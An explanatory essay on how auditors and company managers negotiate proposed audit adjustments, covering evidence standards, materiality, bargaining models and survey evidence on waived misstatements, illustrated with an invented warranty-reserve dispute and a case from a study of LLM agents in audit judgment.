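# How auditors and managers negotiate audit adjustments, when auditors give way, and what this shows about AI agents under pushback

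## How an audit produces a disputed figure

An audit is an independent examination of the accounts a company has prepared about itself. It ends in an audit opinion, a written conclusion on whether those accounts present the company's finances fairly, "in all material respects", under the applicable accounting rules. (British auditors usually conclude on whether the accounts give a "true and fair view".) US law requires public companies to obtain an audit opinion every year. Auditors check samples rather than every transaction, which the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) calls examining evidence "on a test basis". A clean opinion therefore gives what the profession calls reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee.

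Management prepares the company's accounts, and only the company can change them. An auditor who finds an error can propose a correction, and can withhold a clean opinion if the company leaves a serious error in place. Managers often contest the correction, and because each side needs something from the other, the argument tends to become a negotiation.

### The people involved

The chief financial officer (CFO), called the finance director in Britain, manages the preparation of the accounts and usually negotiates disputed figures with the auditor. The board of directors ranks above the CFO, and its audit committee oversees both the financial reporting and the auditor.

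At the audit firm, junior staff and senior associates do most of the testing. The engagement partner directs and reviews their work and is responsible for the opinion. On audits of listed companies, an engagement quality reviewer, who is an experienced auditor from outside the team, also reviews the main judgments before the firm releases its report. The partner has to be able to defend any settlement to this reviewer, whom the CFO may never meet.

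The company under audit pays the auditor's fee. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the audit committee, not the managers, in charge of hiring a listed company's auditor and setting the fee. In Britain, the shareholders vote on the appointment, normally on the board's recommendation. These arrangements put some distance between the auditor and the CFO, but perhaps not much, because the CFO's department supplies the records, answers the audit team's questions and works alongside the team for weeks.

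### What counts as evidence

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator, issues a UK version. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets separate standards for audits of US public companies, and their numbers begin with AS.

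A disputed figure often starts with an analytical procedure, in which the auditor estimates what a balance should be, compares the estimate with the recorded amount, and investigates if the difference is large. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, built several such cases for an experiment on AI agents. In one, a fictional manufacturer has recorded an $850,000 allowance for doubtful accounts, the amount it expects customers never to pay. The audit team applied last year's rate to this year's data and expected $1.95 million. The $1.1 million gap exceeds the $300,000 threshold for investigating further. Management attributes the gap to two customers with signed payment plans, each accounting for $550,000, but its documents support only the first. The evidence therefore supports an allowance of $1.4 million, the expected figure less the one documented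 item. The second payment plan may well exist, but the auditor has no basis for deducting it until someone produces it.

The rule behind that arithmetic is that asking management is not enough. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, inquiry of company personnel "by itself" does not provide sufficient evidence about a relevant claim in the accounts. The international counterpart is ISA 500, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) words the rule slightly more softly. Under the UK standard, inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, so a manager's admission can count for a good deal. But inquiry alone "ordinarily" does not provide sufficient evidence that there is no material misstatement, so a manager's denial needs other support.

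When an analytical procedure shows a significant difference, ISA 520 requires the auditor to ask management about it and to obtain evidence relevant to the answer. Under the US equivalent, AS 2305, management responses "should ordinarily be corroborated with other evidential matter", wording that an archived version on the PCAOB website traces back to audits of 1989. The word "ordinarily" leaves a little room for exceptions, but it does not appear in the matching requirement of AS 2810, the PCAOB standard on evaluating results at the end of the audit. Under that standard, the auditor should corroborate management's explanations of significant unusual or unexpected items, and has to do more work if an explanation is implausible, vague or at odds with other evidence.

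Under AS 1105, corroborating evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company than from inside it, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else. The auditor must also weigh information that contradicts management, not only information that supports it. All of this falls under professional skepticism, which the PCAOB's *AS 2301* defines as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence.

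As Wang reads the standards, if the CFO disagrees without giving a reason, the disagreement carries no weight in the estimate, because it is only the opinion of the party under audit. A comment from the engagement partner is not evidence about the allowance either, but the partner's job is to review the work, so the team has good reason to take the comment seriously and look again.

These rules are current as of December 2026, but the international ones are likely to change. In August, the IAASB (2026) published drafts of revised versions of ISA 500, ISA 520 and ISA 330, which covers how auditors respond to risk, and asked for comments by 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final texts. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, says in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) that the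 drafts would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, where they now need only consider it, and would bar them from designing tests that favour corroborating evidence.

In the United States, by contrast, the PCAOB's new leaders abandoned nearly all pending rule projects in May 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The PCAOB had proposed a replacement for AS 2305 in 2024, but the agenda in its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* now lists no project to replace the standard, so the 1989 sentence remains in force.

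### Materiality, and the list of what remains

A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules and the evidence support. Most audits find some, and many are too small to matter to readers of the accounts. A misstatement is material if its size or nature could change a reader's decisions. Under the Supreme Court test that US auditors use, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

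When planning their work, auditors set an overall materiality figure, commonly a percentage of profit or revenue, and then a lower one, performance materiality, which guides the testing. The second figure is lower to leave a margin for undetected errors. In Wang's fictional audit, the two amounts are $1.5 million and $1.1 million. Auditors also set a much lower threshold for "clearly trivial" misstatements, which they need not track. A misstatement above that threshold belongs on the auditor's list even if it is well short of material.

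The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) sets out the steps for handling any misstatement above the trivial threshold. The auditor tells management about the misstatement and asks for a correction, and this request is the proposed adjustment. (AS 2810 is slightly weaker, requiring only that the auditor communicate the misstatement in time for management to correct it.) Management may then record all of the adjustment, record part of it, or refuse. If it refuses, the auditor has to find out why and take the reasons into account. Whatever management does not correct goes on a list of uncorrected misstatements, and an auditor who accepts leaving it there has waived the adjustment.

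Auditors can legitimately waive adjustments, and routinely do, when the amounts are immaterial. But both sets of standards require them to evaluate uncorrected misstatements individually and in combination. Suppose materiality is $1.0 million and three uncorrected misstatements each overstate profit by $0.4 million. Each is below materiality on its own, but together they overstate profit by $1.2 million, which is above it. ISA 450 also requires the auditor to check, before evaluating the misstatements, that the materiality figure still fits the company's actual results, because the original figure was often based on a forecast.

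Under AS 2810, even a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, affects compliance with a loan agreement, or triggers a manager's bonus. The auditor should also consider which corrections management accepts. Accepting those that raise earnings while resisting those that lower them is a form of bias. It may also indicate bias if management identifies new entries of its own that offset the auditor's corrections.

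The auditor then takes the list to the audit committee, or to whoever else oversees the company's reporting. Under ISA 450 the auditor identifies each material item separately and asks again for correction. The auditor also asks management to state in writing that it believes the uncorrected items are immaterial, individually and in aggregate, with a summary of them attached. If the auditor concludes that a material misstatement remains, they cannot give a clean opinion. The opinion must instead be either qualified, meaning that the accounts are fairly presented except for a stated problem, or adverse, meaning that the accounts as a whole are not fairly presented.

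### Why estimates are easier to dispute

ISA 450 suggests sorting misstatements by how they arise. If a clerk enters an $80,000 invoice as $8,000, the misstatement is factual, and the invoice shows the correct amount. A projected misstatement arises when the auditor finds errors in a sample and extrapolates them to the whole population. Management can contest the extrapolation or examine the whole population to establish the actual amount. Judgmental misstatements are harder to resolve. They arise when the auditor thinks one of management's judgments is unreasonable, often a judgment behind an estimate, and there may be no document that shows the right answer.

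A warranty reserve, for example, is the amount a company sets aside for the future cost of repairing or replacing goods it has already sold, so at year end much of what it measures has not happened yet. *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019) includes an illustration in which a manufacturer has lowered its reserve relative to sales, citing three years of gradually falling claims. The trend is real and the argument is reasonable. But the manufacturer has also just laid off a tenth of its production workers and plans to cut more, which could hurt morale, then quality, and eventually push claims back up. Two competent people could estimate different reserves from these facts.

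Under AS 2810, if the evidence supports a range of reasonable estimates and the company's figure falls inside it, there is ordinarily no misstatement, even if the evidence fits another figure in the range better. If the company's figure falls outside the range, the misstatement is only the difference between it and the nearest end of the range. So when auditors and managers argue about how wide the range should be, they are also arguing about whether the company has to correct its figure, and by how much.

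If each of a company's estimates is reasonable on its own but all of them lean towards higher earnings, the auditor should consider whether management is biased. This safeguard helps the auditor judge the estimates as a whole, but it doesn't establish what any single reserve should be.

### A warranty reserve in dispute

Later sections also use the following invented example. A manufacturer has recorded a warranty reserve of $2.0 million. The audit team has reviewed past claims, current repair costs and claims received after the year end, and this evidence supports a reserve of $3.4 million.

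| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Overall materiality | $1.0 million |
| Warranty reserve in the draft accounts | $2.0 million |
| Reserve that the auditor's evidence supports | $3.4 million |
| Proposed adjustment | $1.4 million |

Recording the adjustment would add $1.4 million to the year's expenses and reduce profit before tax by the same amount. The misstatement exceeds materiality on its own, so on the present evidence the auditor cannot waive it and still give a clean opinion.

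The figure could change for good reasons. If the company produced records that supported a range of, say, $2.8 million to $3.6 million, the misstatement would shrink to $0.8 million, the distance from the recorded $2.0 million to the bottom of the range. Taken alone, that would be below materiality. A partial correction would also bring the uncorrected amount below materiality, without any new evidence about warranty claims. If management corrected more than $0.4 million, less than $1.0 million would remain.

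The CFO objects to the adjustment. The company changed the product's design halfway through the year, and the CFO argues that units sold since then will fail less often than the older units the auditor's figures are based on. This is plausible and, if true, would justify a lower reserve, but so far the CFO has supplied no failure data for the new design.

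## Negotiation over the accounts: the model and the field evidence

When the CFO in the warranty dispute objects to the $1.4 million adjustment, a negotiation may follow, but much of what auditors and managers say to each other isn't negotiation. Beattie, Fearnley and Hines interviewed directors and auditors of nine British listed companies for a 2011 book. Their later summary, *Auditor-Client Interactions in the Changed UK Regulatory Environment*, gives working definitions of discussion and negotiation. A discussion takes place when somebody raises a matter and the participants consider it, in speech or in writing. A negotiation takes place when participants have conflicting views and reconcile them through concessions by at least one participant.

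Plenty of conversations involve no dispute at all. If the CFO rings the engagement partner in October to ask how the company should account for a new kind of warranty contract, that is consultation, because neither of them has taken a position yet. If the auditor points out a mistyped invoice and the accounts department fixes it the same afternoon, the accounts have changed without any conflict of views. (It could still become a negotiation if the CFO replied that the amount was too small to bother with.)

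The definition doesn't specify why someone gives way. A CFO can negotiate a lower reserve by producing failure data for the redesigned product or by threatening to change auditors. We therefore can't learn how often pressure works by counting negotiations, but the counts do show roughly how common negotiation is. Beattie, Fearnley and Hines had earlier surveyed British CFOs, audit partners and audit committee chairs about 35 accounting issues in their latest financial year. They received 498 usable replies, a 36% response rate. On average, respondents reported discussing 11.3 issues and negotiating 1.7.

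### A bargaining model of the audit

In that survey, talks with the auditor changed the accounting numbers on an average of 1.5 issues and the disclosures on 2.4. These figures support the claim in *Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Antle and Nalebuff, 1991) that audited accounts are best seen as the joint product of the auditor and the manager. Investors can't observe how the final figures are reached, because they see neither the draft accounts nor the argument over them.

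Auditors have a reputation for conservatism, which means that when in doubt they prefer lower profits and larger liabilities. In their model of the negotiation over the accounts, Antle and Nalebuff assumed instead that the auditor's loss from error is symmetric, so that overstating profit by $1 million hurts the auditor exactly as much as understating it by the same amount. They concluded that auditors are not conservative, and that a conservative report is never issued.

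The word "never" is surprising, but a small example with invented numbers shows how such a result can arise. The example is much simpler than a full bargaining model and is not Antle and Nalebuff's own derivation.

Suppose the CFO knows the correct warranty reserve, while the auditor knows only that it is equally likely to be $3.0 million, $3.4 million or $3.8 million. The CFO wants a low reserve because it raises reported profit, and the auditor wants the reported reserve to be right. The auditor proposes a reserve, and the CFO accepts it or objects. If the CFO objects, the auditor can do further audit work, which reveals the correct reserve but costs the auditor as much as a $0.2 million error in the reserve would.

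| Correct reserve | Auditor proposes $3.4 million | Auditor proposes $3.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3.0 million | CFO objects; further work leads to $3.0 million | CFO objects; further work leads to $3.0 million |
| $3.4 million | CFO accepts; the figure is correct | CFO objects; further work leads to $3.4 million |
| $3.8 million | CFO accepts; the reserve is $0.4 million too low | CFO accepts; the figure is correct |

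None of the six outcomes leaves the reserve too high, because a CFO facing an excessive reserve always complains. But the reserve can end up too low. If the correct reserve is $3.8 million and the auditor proposes $3.4 million, the CFO keeps quiet, since more work could only make the outcome worse for the CFO. The auditor should therefore worry a little when a CFO accepts a proposal without argument.

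An auditor who understands this will open with a high proposal. A proposal of $3.4 million carries a one-in-three chance of paying $0.2 million for further work and a one-in-three chance of a $0.4 million error, for an average cost of (0.2 + 0.4) / 3, or $0.2 million. A proposal of $3.8 million carries a two-in-three chance of paying for the work and no chance of an error, for an average cost of (0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about $0.13 million. The auditor therefore sounds conservative in the meeting, although the resulting accounts are not conservative.

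The example also depends on the auditor's readiness to check. If the auditor gave way whenever the CFO objected, every CFO would object, including the one who knows that the correct reserve is $3.8 million, and the auditor could learn nothing about warranty claims from an objection.

McCracken (2002), in *An Extension of Antle and Nalebuff's Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. If overstatement costs the auditor more than an equal understatement, auditors can be conservative, and users of the accounts do receive conservative reports. In the warranty example, suppose that understating profit costs the auditor only a fifth as much as overstating it. The auditor proposes a reserve of $3.8 million and the CFO objects. At worst the correct reserve is $3.0 million, so insisting on $3.8 million would cost the auditor the equivalent of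 $0.16 million, which is less than the $0.2 million it would cost to investigate. The auditor therefore refuses to look any further, and the reserve stays at $3.8 million whatever the correct figure is. This auditor holds firm but is no more responsive to evidence than one who gives in.

McCracken's assumption is probably closer to most auditors' situation, since investors who overpaid for shares have an obvious grievance. But regulators sometimes punish errors that lowered profit. Yim (2013), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, cites the PCAOB's $2 million fine against Ernst & Young over its audits of Medicis Pharmaceutical, where the disputed amount was a reserve for product returns. Medicis restated six years of accounts and said afterwards that it had been more profitable over that period than it first reported.

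Managers don't always want higher profits either. In a 1998 speech Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accused some companies of overestimating liabilities such as warranty costs in good years so that they could release the excess in bad ones. He called these reserves "cookie jars". A CFO doing this would have no reason to object to an excessive reserve, so the simple argument for "never" fails.

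Yim built a separate model of companies of this kind that helps explain why an auditor might let a known misstatement stand. The auditor in the model can work out the exact amount of manipulation, *a*. Leaving it uncorrected carries an expected liability cost of *ka*²/2, where *k* is a constant. Insisting on a correction also has a cost, known only to the auditor, which can include weeks of argument, research into the rules, winning the support of the firm's national office, and a worse relationship with the client. The auditor requires the adjustment only if insisting costs no more than the expected liability.

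Because the amount is squared, halving a misstatement cuts the expected liability to a quarter. If *k* is 1 and the cost of insisting is 0.5, with all amounts in millions of dollars, the auditor insists on correcting a misstatement of 1.4, which has an expected liability of 0.98. The auditor lets a misstatement of 0.7 go because its expected liability is only about 0.25. The CFO has offered no evidence in either case. The decision depends on how much trouble the correction would cause the auditor, which the company can't see, so it looks partly random from outside.

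Yim describes this as a simplified "take-it-or-leave-it" game, with no counter-offers. That leaves out the ending that auditors report most often.

### What partners and CFOs remember

For *Evidence About Auditor–Client Management Negotiation Concerning Client's Financial Reporting* (2001), Gibbins, Salterio and Webb asked 93 experienced Canadian audit partners to pick a real negotiation and answer questions about it. They organised the questionnaire around a model with three parts: an accounting issue, the auditor and client's process for dealing with it, and the accounting outcome. The model places these parts within the circumstances that affect a negotiation, such as the accounting standards and each side's expertise.

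Beattie, Fearnley and Brandt (2004), in *A Grounded Theory Model of Auditor-Client Negotiations*, summarise where those negotiations ended:

| Outcome, as the partners recalled it | Share of negotiations |
|---|---|
| Between the two original positions | 41% |
| The auditor's original position | 32% |
| A new solution | 16% |
| The client's original position | 4% |

Partners thus remembered complete victories eight times as often as complete defeats. That may be accurate, but they chose the cases themselves, and people rarely choose a defeat as an example of their work. The partners also rated accounting standards and their own firms' expertise as the most important influences, an answer that reflects well on the profession. Gibbins and colleagues did not ask the clients for their version.

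The 41% is even harder to interpret. In the warranty dispute, $2.7 million is halfway between the company's $2.0 million and the auditor's $3.4 million. The two sides might settle there because the CFO produced failure data that justified $2.7 million, or because everybody was tired. A questionnaire that records only the positions would show the same result in either case.

Gibbins, McCracken and Salterio later surveyed Canadian CFOs, in studies published in 2005 and 2007. Beattie, Fearnley and Hines reviewed this work alongside the British surveys and report that the groups' answers were substantially consistent. This makes it less likely that partners invented the general picture, though agreement between groups is weaker evidence than two people agreeing about the same dispute. The 2007 study found that CFOs may keep the partner uninformed while they decide how to treat an issue, because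 they regard the accounts as theirs. In those cases, the CFO may have settled on an answer before what the partner remembers as the start of the negotiation.

The British evidence began with a survey by Beattie, Fearnley and Brandt, published in 2000, which covered 46 audit-related issues over three years. They approached 300 finance directors and 307 audit partners of listed companies, and 51% of the directors and 80% of the partners responded. Compliance dominated the discussions, while accounting treatments and audit fees dominated the negotiations. Finance directors reported an average of 1.3 changes to the accounting numbers and 2.9 to disclosures, while partners reported 3.4 and 6.1.

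Partners reported more than twice as many changes as finance directors. Memory or pride could explain some of the difference. The two groups may also have been thinking of different companies, or have judged differently whether the auditor's comments had caused a change. Both groups agreed that interaction with the auditor altered the accounts.

All these surveys rely on recalled negotiations, so they provide little evidence about the arguments that client pressure prevented. More replies wouldn't fix this. An auditor who expects a fight over a reserve and decides not to mention it has no negotiation to recall, and the CFO may not even know there was an issue.

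### The partner as manager of the relationship

Interviews show more clearly how a particular argument went. Beattie and colleagues asked to interview six finance directors who had reported a lot of discussion and negotiation in the survey, and all six agreed. With the directors' permission, the researchers also interviewed the audit partner each had negotiated with. They asked each person to tell the story of the disputes, pressed for causes and consequences, and checked what they could against the published accounts. The interviews covered 22 significant accounting issues.

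On four of the 22 issues, the researchers judged that the accounting was poor or followed the letter of the rules while evading their purpose. Three of the four arose at one small, family-controlled company that was considering a sale. Its chairman was dominant and saw little value in the audit, and the finance director and the partner got on badly. On the fourth, at another company, the partner accepted the company's treatment subject to conditions and the two sides agreed easily, so an easy negotiation can evidently end badly too. The partner did not take a firm position on any of the four issues.

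From these stories the researchers classified audit partners into types. A "crusader" will go beyond the strict duties of the job to get what they think is the right result. A "safe pair of hands" identifies closely with the client but upholds the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. An "accommodator" wants to be helpful and will knowingly bend the rules in some circumstances, such as client pressure. A "truster" is not sceptical enough and lets things through, typically because the client has a good reputation.

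Accommodators and trusters may sign the same inaccurate accounts for different reasons. The accommodator knows that the company's figure is doubtful and gives way anyway, while the truster never finds out that it is doubtful. A rule that made it easier to resist pressure might help the accommodator, but it would do little for a truster who feels no pressure. Both types sometimes failed to consult colleagues properly, and the partners who most needed advice seemed least inclined to ask for it.

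I would not lean too hard on the link between a partner's integrity and the quality of the accounts, however.

The researchers judged both the outcome and the partner's integrity from the same interviews, so a partner who had agreed to something dubious was likely to be rated lower for integrity.

McCracken, Salterio and Gibbins (2008) repeated the approach in Canada, interviewing eight pairs of audit partners and CFOs about conditions in 2001. As Beattie, Fearnley and Hines summarise the results, some CFOs treated the partner as an "expert advisor" and brought problems to them early. Others saw the accounts as their own territory and the partner as a "police officer". In both cases the partner took responsibility for managing the relationship and tried to keep the client happy.

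The partner therefore has to settle the warranty reserve while staying on good terms with the CFO, since they will work together again next year if the company keeps the firm on. In Yim's terms, the partner has more to lose by insisting when the argument damages that relationship. But a good relationship can also help the accounts. Beattie and colleagues found that steady contact let partners and finance directors resolve problems as they arose, whereas late objections from an audit firm's technical reviewers irritated finance directors and put everyone under time pressure. The good or very good relationships in their study all involved partners of high integrity. Keeping a client happy by being available during the year is quite different from dropping an adjustment to please it.

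### The British interviews ten years later

Beattie, Fearnley and Hines did their own interviews between December 2007 and April 2008, after Britain had adopted international accounting standards for listed groups and stepped up its inspection of accounts and audits. They wanted to know whether the earlier findings still held. They studied 45 interactions over financial reporting at nine companies, and this time sought the audit committee chair's version of events as well as the CFO's and the audit partner's.

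About a third of the interactions were negotiations, and intense conflict seemed rarer than before. The researchers classed none of the 45 outcomes as non-compliant or unacceptable, compared with four in the earlier study. They credit the tougher enforcement regime, under which all the parties wanted to avoid trouble with the inspectors.

In 49% of the interactions, the parties settled a judgment easily and reached an acceptable outcome. Typically the partner questioned a valuation, the CFO did more work and came back with evidence, and the partner and the audit committee accepted it. The partners seem to have changed their minds because of the evidence, although Beattie, Fearnley and Hines also report that partners did not normally challenge the information CFOs supplied to justify their figures. The researchers often couldn't assess a judgment itself, so they graded it on whether the company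 had followed the required process, which a company could do and still produce a poor estimate.

There are other reasons to treat the perfect score with care. The earlier study had approached finance directors who reported a lot of negotiation, while the later one chose companies to cover a range of sizes, industries and audit firms. People who fear inspectors also have more reason to hide a broken rule from researchers, even when promised confidentiality. At one company the CFO and the audit committee chair refused to let the detailed story be published, and another company allowed no direct quotations. The chief executive or chairman had intervened in both cases.

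Still, the two studies used the same methods and much the same research team, and the people at each company, interviewed separately, gave broadly consistent accounts. Stronger enforcement probably reduced the number of bad outcomes, but nine cooperative companies are too few to show that it eliminated them.

### Can anyone negotiate a fact or a rule?

Some people in the field dislike the word "negotiation", or at least its suggestion of rival camps. One audit committee chair in the later study complained that some of the literature made the parties sound as if they were spying on each other, when they were working together on a common problem. Another objection is that an auditor who bargains has misunderstood the job, because the company either owes the money or doesn't, and an accounting standard either permits a treatment or forbids it.

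Few disputes are so clear, which is part of the reply. Of the 45 interactions, 69% were matters of judgment, 20% involved both judgment and a rule, and only 11% depended on a rule alone.

Clear rules did not prevent negotiation, though. In Beattie, Fearnley and Hines's case-by-case results, three of the five purely rule-based issues became negotiations, compared with eight of the 31 pure judgments. Five is a very small sample, but managers sometimes argued that the rule itself produced a bad answer, and occasionally the auditors agreed. One CFO described "a rather silly situation" in which the auditors accepted that the treatment made no sense and required it anyway. The rule left little room for compromise, and the company complied.

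The structure of an audit also makes negotiation hard to avoid. Beattie and colleagues use the anthropologist Philip Gulliver's definition of negotiation, in which disputing parties try to reach a joint decision without a third party compelling them. No third party compels the auditor and the CFO, but they have to agree on something unless one of them is willing to accept a qualified opinion or a broken relationship.

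Not every agreement is legitimate. Beattie and colleagues distinguish compromises within the accounting rules from those outside them, and the objection of principle is strong against the second kind. If the evidence supports any warranty reserve from $2.8 million to $3.6 million, a settlement at $3.0 million breaks no rule, but one at $2.5 million leaves a misstatement of $0.3 million.

Materiality complicates even this distinction, because a partial correction can reduce a known error to below the materiality threshold. If the CFO offered to record $0.5 million of the $1.4 million adjustment, and nothing else made the remaining $0.9 million material, the auditor could accept and still give a clean opinion. The auditing standards would then have allowed the two sides to bargain over a known error.

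## What counts as a concession, and how often auditors make one

Suppose the warranty dispute ends with the company recording $0.7 million of the $1.4 million adjustment. A concession is any move from a stated position towards the other side's, whatever the reason, so the auditor has made one. New failure data may have justified revising the estimate, in which case the unrecorded $0.7 million isn't an error. Or both sides may have been tired and split the difference. At least two other explanations fit the same figures.

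Perhaps the $1.4 million covered two product lines at $0.7 million each, and the company corrected one but didn't want to bother with the other. The auditor still thought the second line's reserve was too low but waived the item because it was immaterial.

Or the company may already have had other uncorrected errors that overstated profit by $0.5 million. The unrecorded $0.7 million would bring the total to $1.2 million, above the $1.0 million materiality threshold. An auditor who signed anyway, with no new evidence in the file, gave up a material adjustment without support.

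These categories overlap. "Splitting the difference" describes how the parties arrived at a number and "immaterial" describes the error they left uncorrected, so a split can leave either a material or an immaterial error.

### Telling them apart

If the auditor really revised the estimate, a colleague who missed all the meetings should be able to work out the new figure from the file. The size of the move matters because a genuine document that justifies a reserve of $3.1 million can easily be used as cover for a move to $2.7 million. A good argument can also justify a revision, for instance if the CFO shows that the auditor counted one factory's repairs twice.

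An item counts as immaterial if it falls short of materiality in both size and nature, taken together with everything else on the list, against a threshold that the auditor set before the negotiation began. The timing matters because the threshold is a judgment. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper found in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements* that auditors' actual thresholds don't simply follow rules of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax income. A partner therefore has some room to raise the threshold late in the audit and claim that the higher figure was appropriate all along. A late change can be legitimate, though, since the auditor has to check the threshold against the year's actual results. Auditors also have discretion over the qualitative factors. Messier and Schmidt (2018), in *Offsetting Misstatements*, cite research in which auditors were more willing to consider factors that made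 an adjustment look less material than factors that made it look more so.

The test for a split is whether a different opening position would have changed the settlement. If the reserve would have ended up at $2.9 million instead of $2.7 million had the auditor opened at $3.8 million instead of $3.4 million, then bargaining influenced the settlement, because the failure data don't change with the auditor's opening bid.

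An auditor has abandoned a material point if the misstatement left uncorrected is material on the auditor's own best estimate, and the file contains no new evidence or valid argument since the auditor last called it material. The concession is still unsupported even if the reserve later turns out to be adequate.

### Splitting what the evidence leaves

Now suppose the CFO finds documents that justify $0.3 million of the claim about the new design, so the adjustment falls to $1.1 million. Neither side can persuade the other about the rest, and they agree to halve it.

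| Stage | Reserve the evidence supports | Reserve in the accounts | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's first proposal | $3.4 million | $2.0 million | $1.4 million |
| After the CFO's documents | $3.1 million | $2.0 million | $1.1 million |
| After the split | $3.1 million | $2.55 million | $0.55 million |

The company records $0.55 million and leaves $0.55 million uncorrected. The uncorrected amount is below materiality, so unless something else makes it material, the auditor can give a clean opinion. The auditor couldn't have done so the day before, and nobody has learned anything new about warranty claims since then.

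Much can be said in the auditor's defence. They asked for the whole correction, as ISA 450 requires, and they have no power to make entries in the company's books. Refusing the offer might have left investors with a reserve of $2.0 million and a qualified opinion, when a figure closer to the evidence was available. It's also a bit odd to be precise about $3.1 million when most of the repairs haven't happened yet. If the evidence supported anything from $2.5 million to $3.7 million, a reserve of $2.55 million would need no correction.

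That last argument doesn't justify splitting the difference, though. An auditor who believed in a range that wide should have said so before the negotiation began, and then there would have been no misstatement to halve.

Halving the gap also treats the company's draft figure as if it were evidence. If the CFO had started from $1.4 million, halving the gap would have produced a reserve of $2.25 million, and a CFO who notices this will start lower next year. The uncorrected half also leaves the auditor less room for other errors. If the auditor and CFO halve another gap of the same size, the uncorrected total reaches $1.1 million and is material again.

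Even alone, $0.55 million might be too much to leave uncorrected. Suppose performance materiality, the lower threshold that guides the testing, was $0.5 million. Messier and Schmidt report that practitioners disagree about amounts between this threshold and overall materiality. Some argue that the accounts as a whole aren't materially wrong, so the company needn't correct anything. Others argue that one account is materially wrong, so the accounts as a whole are too. Auditing standards don't clearly favour either view, but most of the 143 German auditors in Messier and Schmidt's experiment adjusted for misstatements in this range.

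How much the auditor has conceded depends largely on what the file records. If it still puts the supported reserve at $3.1 million and lists $0.55 million as uncorrected, the auditor has stopped insisting on the full correction without changing their view of what the evidence supports. The audit committee can see the uncorrected amount, and the auditor has to add it to the other uncorrected misstatements. The clean opinion may be defensible, even though nothing justified leaving $0.55 million, rather than some other amount, uncorrected.

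If the auditor instead writes in the file that $2.55 million is, on reflection, a reasonable estimate, the remainder disappears from the list, and a later reviewer will mistake a negotiated figure for the auditor's own conclusion. This seems clearly wrong, even though investors would see the same reserve either way.

### How often companies leave adjustments unrecorded

Audit files are confidential, so evidence on waivers comes mostly from the few firms and regulators that have given researchers access, and from auditors' recollections. *The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements* (Braun, 2001) cites an early estimate from *An Examination of Factors Affecting the Decision to Waive Audit Adjustments* (Wright and Wright, 1997). *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) draws on the recollections of 253 auditors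 at one large firm, who were asked about clients they believed were managing earnings, or steering reported profit towards a figure the company wants.

Joe, Wright and Wright (2011) used the working papers of 163 audits that a Big 4 firm carried out in 2002. An earlier version of their paper was titled *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment*. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2022) used a much larger sample of audits that the PCAOB had inspected. Its rates in the table come from the 2020 working paper, which Dunshee (2020) quotes in *Blockchain & Internal Control*, a blog post for corporate lawyers.

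| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and Wright | Material errors | About 50% waived |
| Nelson and colleagues | 515 suspected attempts to manage earnings | 44% adjusted |
| Joe, Wright and Wright | 458 proposed adjustments | 24.2% waived |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 3,144 audits | Management corrected every misstatement about 12% of the time and waived every proposed adjustment about 50% of the time |

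Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they have different denominators. If a company records one adjustment of $5 million and waives nine of $50,000 each, it has waived 90% of the adjustments but only about 8% of their total dollar value.

For the same reason, the fall from 50% to 24.2% is hard to interpret. The 50% refers to material errors and the 24.2% to all proposed adjustments. An earlier version of Joe, Wright and Wright's paper describes a dramatic reduction compared with previous studies and suggests that auditors and clients had become more conservative after the accounting scandals of the time. That is plausible, since signing doubtful accounts was especially risky in 2002, but auditors may also have proposed fewer corrections that they expected to end up waiving.

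The study of suspected earnings management comes closest to separating the kinds of concession, because the auditors explained why they hadn't required a correction. According to Yim's summary, in 21% of the 515 cases the auditor believed the client had shown that it complied with the accounting rules. Another 18% went uncorrected for other reasons, usually because they were immaterial. In the remaining uncorrected cases, 17% of the total or roughly 88, the auditor lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong.

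In those 88 or so cases, the auditors suspected manipulation but let it stand because they couldn't prove it, even though management's own assertion isn't supposed to be sufficient evidence either. Some of these auditors may have had only a hunch, which it was reasonable to drop. Others may have taken on a burden of proof that belonged to the company. The percentages don't show how many auditors were in each group, and they rest on the auditors' own explanations of their decisions.

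The seriousness of the claim that auditors waived half of all material errors depends on what "material" means. If it means large enough to change an investor's decision, and the errors stayed in accounts that received clean opinions, the claim would be an indictment of the profession. But it may mean only that the errors were above some numerical threshold. *Audit Partners' Role in Material Misstatement Resolution* (Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues, 2023), based on a survey of 462 audit partners and interviews with 24 partners, CFOs and audit committee members, reports that partners use qualitative factors to waive some material misstatements. These factors may be good reasons to think a large error wouldn't matter to readers, or partners may use them to justify giving in.

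The same survey helps set an upper limit on how often auditors waive material misstatements. Partners identified material misstatements in about 9% of their public-company audits and 15% of their private ones. If they waived half of these, about one public-company audit in 22 would end with a waived material misstatement. By contrast, Choudhary and colleagues estimated that auditors detect misstatements of some size in at least 80% of draft accounts. Most waivers therefore probably concern small items, although partners could report only the misstatements they recognised as material.

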